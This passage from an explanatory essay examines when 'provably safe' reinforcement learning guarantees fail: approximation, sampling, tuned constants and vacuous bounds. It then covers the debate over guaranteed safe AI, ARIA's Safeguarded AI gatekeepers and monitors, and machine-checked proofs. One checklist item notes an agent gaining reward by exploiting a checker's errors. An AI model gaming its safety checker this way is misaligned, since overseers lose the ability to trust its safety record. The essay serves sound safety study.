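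Safety proofs often need an inequality to hold everywhere, such as at every state on a boundary or under every credible theory. An average can be acceptable even when the inequality fails in a critical place. The harm checker's proof therefore no longer holds when the checker uses the posterior average, and a reachability network with a tiny average error can still let vehicles collide. The driving ensemble that takes the mean of its members' steering has the same problem. Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer also plans in an average environment, but its proof still holds because it subtracts a penalty at least as large as the error that averaging causes.

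Replacing a true reference policy with a learned one weakens guarantees in a different way. It undermines a language model's KL penalty and best-of-n sampling from an imitation of a person. Constrained policy optimisation avoids the problem because each update starts from the agent's own previous policy, whose probabilities the program can calculate exactly.

Several proofs rely on a set that contains the truth, and a small sample may not contain it. This risk applies to the imitator's ensemble, the harm checker's sampled theories and the handful of models used in sampling-based exploration. Even if five networks were independent random draws from the posterior, all five would miss a theory with a weight of 10% in 59% of cases. Lin and Bansal's tests of reachability networks also use samples, but their guarantee remains valid because it is only that failures are rare, which a sample can support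 without containing the worst case.

A guarantee that depends on unknown constants can break when someone replaces them with numbers that work well in tests. SafeMDP's rover used a margin of 1.4 standard deviations where the theorem required hundreds, and researchers chose the thresholds in the safe policy improvement experiments by performance. Tuning can also cause the violations it is meant to prevent. Oh and colleagues had to let a car break its limits to find the threshold that would keep it within them. The quantilizer's bound holds for every value of its fraction q, so tuning q doesn't break the guarantee, though the bound becomes looser as q shrinks.

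Other bounds remain true but become vacuous. The bound on how many questions the imitator asks grows with at least the fourth power of the inverse prior weight, and the bound on CPO's excess cost grows with the square of the planning horizon. The data SPIBB requires also grows with the square of the horizon and, in the original theorem, with the number of states. Testing a finished policy involves none of these factors.

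### Approximations with a known direction of error

A designer can often keep a guarantee without knowing the size of an approximation's error, as long as the error can only be on the side of caution. The shield for finite models uses an upper bound on risk, so stopping the calculation early makes the robot more cautious but no less safe. The pessimistic imitator is useful as a base policy for the same reason.

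Which direction of approximation error helps depends on what is to be proved. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) looks for conditions in which a learned network traffic controller does much worse than it could. Ideally, the controller would be compared with the best possible policy in every scenario, but computing that policy is intractable, so the paper's system, REGUARD, compares it with the best of several established hand-written methods.

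No hand-written method can beat the best possible policy, so the measured shortfall is never larger than the true one. Let ε be the amount by which the search misses the largest measurable shortfall, and δ the amount by which the hand-written methods fall short of the best policy in the true worst scenario. Then

true shortfall in the scenario found ≥ worst true shortfall − ε − δ.

In one feasible scenario with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, a learned controller called Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, an older hand-written method. Finding such a scenario proves that the controller can fail, however crude the approximate search was. But if REGUARD finds only small shortfalls, an operator can't conclude that the controller is safe without knowing ε and δ, which the formula doesn't provide.

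### What unlimited computing would fix

A computer of unlimited speed could fill any reachability grid, solve both NP-hard problems and search every theory on a finite list. It could also run the exact cautious imitator, which would then give the KL penalty a sound reference. It still couldn't run Solomonoff induction. For learning in a simulator, it could run as many practice episodes as a theorem requires, which would remove the shortage of data.

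Even in a 25-square grid, SPIBB's theorem requires about 33 million observations of an action in a given state, and more computing power would not produce more records of real events. A clinic that gave one treatment to one kind of patient 100 times a day would need about 900 years to collect that many records.

More computing power also can't ensure realizability. If the true floor is neither damp nor icy, exact Bayesian reasoning about those two hypotheses still gives the wrong risk. Extra computation can't reveal how sharply an unmeasured slope bends, or let a cautious controller save a cube that is already sliding off a table. A perfect imitator of a reckless demonstrator will also be reckless.

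Improving the algorithm does not correct a wrong definition of harm. Suppose the corridor robot's cost function counts only its own falls. Running into a person then adds nothing to the cost, so the exact solution of the CMDP will include collisions whenever they save battery. Better optimisation can make such mistakes worse, as it did for the silent teacher.

### Questions to ask of a provably safe method

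1. **What does the theorem limit?** A low average cost, a low chance of any accident and a reward no worse than before are different promises. The theorem may also apply to one step, one episode or a whole lifetime, and it may exclude training.
2. **Is the program in the experiments the one in the theorem?** The changes are often in a section on practical implementation, where a paper may replace an exact quantity with a network or drop a term that made learning slow.
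3. **Can anyone check the premises before deployment?** A safe starting state may be easy to verify. A bound on an unknown function's norm, or a nonzero prior weight on the truth, usually isn't.
4. **What number does the bound give with the published settings?** The bound may be vacuous there, as SPIBB's was in its experiments.
5. **If an estimate is wrong, does the agent become more cautious or less?** An estimate that can err in either direction needs a margin, and someone has to justify its size.
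6. **How did the designers choose the constants?** Constants tuned on the final task may have required the very accidents the method is meant to prevent.
7. **Did the agent achieve anything?** Some CPO agents rarely broke their limits because they hardly attempted the task. A safety record needs a reward figure next to it.
8. **Will the test conditions last?** An agent that keeps learning may find states that were rare in the tests, especially if it gains reward by exploiting a checker's errors.

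A method can do badly on these questions and still be the best one available, because ordinary reinforcement learning has no guarantee at all. The answers show whether a safety claim depends on the proof or on the experiments.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving the most capable AI systems a quantitative guarantee of this kind, built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model. In the corridor, these would be the MDP, the 5% limit on falls and the calculation behind the shield.

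Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact Bayesian induction is intractable, and they rank world models, specifications and verifiers by level rather than assuming that every part can be ideal. They also allow conservative world models, which include every event that can really happen and some that can't, so a proof that covers all the modelled events also covers the real ones. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model needs only the detail its specification and intended use require.

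Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults in the Perseverance rover's Mars lander, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Eliminating every software fault would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

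Biological risks look even harder. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless might require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of a real body to start from. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar objection and estimates that the missing biology would take something like a thousand years of progress.

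One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals make. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. This makes the proof far more feasible, but its value then depends on the list, because a machine can satisfy the specification and still produce a dangerous virus that nobody has listed.

Dickson also asks how a customer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, rather than one with different wiring or a hidden back door. A chatbot's users can check even less, since they can't inspect the remote system. So a proof about a deployed system would need continuing physical inspections to go with it.

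*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. Under these definitions, it proves that a system people are entitled to assume is safe cannot also be generally intelligent. This doesn't rule out useful guarantees, because a system can be valuable without matching people on every task. A conservative filter, for example, already gives up some performance for safety.

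The largest practical test of the idea, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it under David Dalrymple in 2024, in part to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. In the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely and puts more weight on making society resilient.

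In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI models and moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications.

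According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million, of which £22 million supports eight cybersecurity projects. It is due to end in late 2027. Most of the new work is on software, where Dickson agrees that formal verification is useful, while physical systems such as power grids and medical devices remain a later goal. This shift postpones the projects that would have tested Dickson's objections, but it doesn't confirm them, because ARIA attributes the shift to the speed of AI progress and not to the difficulty of modelling the world.

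### What cheaper machine-written proofs change

When Dickson wrote in 2024, formal proofs still took experts a lot of time. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how much that has changed. Anthropic's Claude model, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of proof in 11 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step.

An untrustworthy model can still produce a trustworthy proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker could be faulty, and Lean has had bugs. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's core exists in several programming languages, so people can cross-check a proof with versions that are unlikely to share a bug.

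In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, applied this approach to everyday software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs ran to 180 million lines.

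The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. No fuzz test can try every input, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible 100-byte inputs alone. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements about all inputs within given limits, then proved them for 239 entry points (the places where a test calls a library), with about 750,000 lines of proof for each. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

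The work also exposed bugs that tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. But as RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains, the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof. They apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a mathematical model of Linux.

The safe set could gain the most of the seven cases. Ammann proposes using AI to find "neural certificates", learned functions that prove a property and are much easier to check than to find. A reachability network could serve as one if a checker confirmed that its value is never too high. The guarantee would then cover every state in the model, whereas Lin and Bansal's tests can only show that failures are rare. The software proofs don't show that this is feasible for large networks, and the thesis treats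 it as a research goal.

Easily produced machine-checked proofs could also catch mistakes in safety theory. The proof of Soft-SPIBB's first theorem uses a statistical inequality in a way that later researchers could not justify, and a proof checker would have rejected it without the missing step. The checker would not have caught the problem with the second theorem, whose reasoning may be valid but whose assumption fails in very simple environments. A checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so researchers would still have to find out whether the assumptions are true.

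Writing the right specification is a separate difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 looked for them by trying to write informal proofs that the code was correct. It found all 21 when researchers told it the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. Newer models remembered many of the older bugs from their training data, so both figures may be too high, but this wouldn't explain the gap.

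Those rules described, for example, how an image decoder should behave. Rules about harm to people are much harder to state, and nobody can infer them from source code. Metz (2026), in *Cyber Defence*, notes that even for ordinary software, someone must write the specification before an AI system can prove anything, and designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong in use.

As machines write more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore also funding tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and run-time monitors that check whether new observations still fit the mathematical model. Such a monitor might have detected that the robot was skidding on one dash in five on a floor its model represented as damp.
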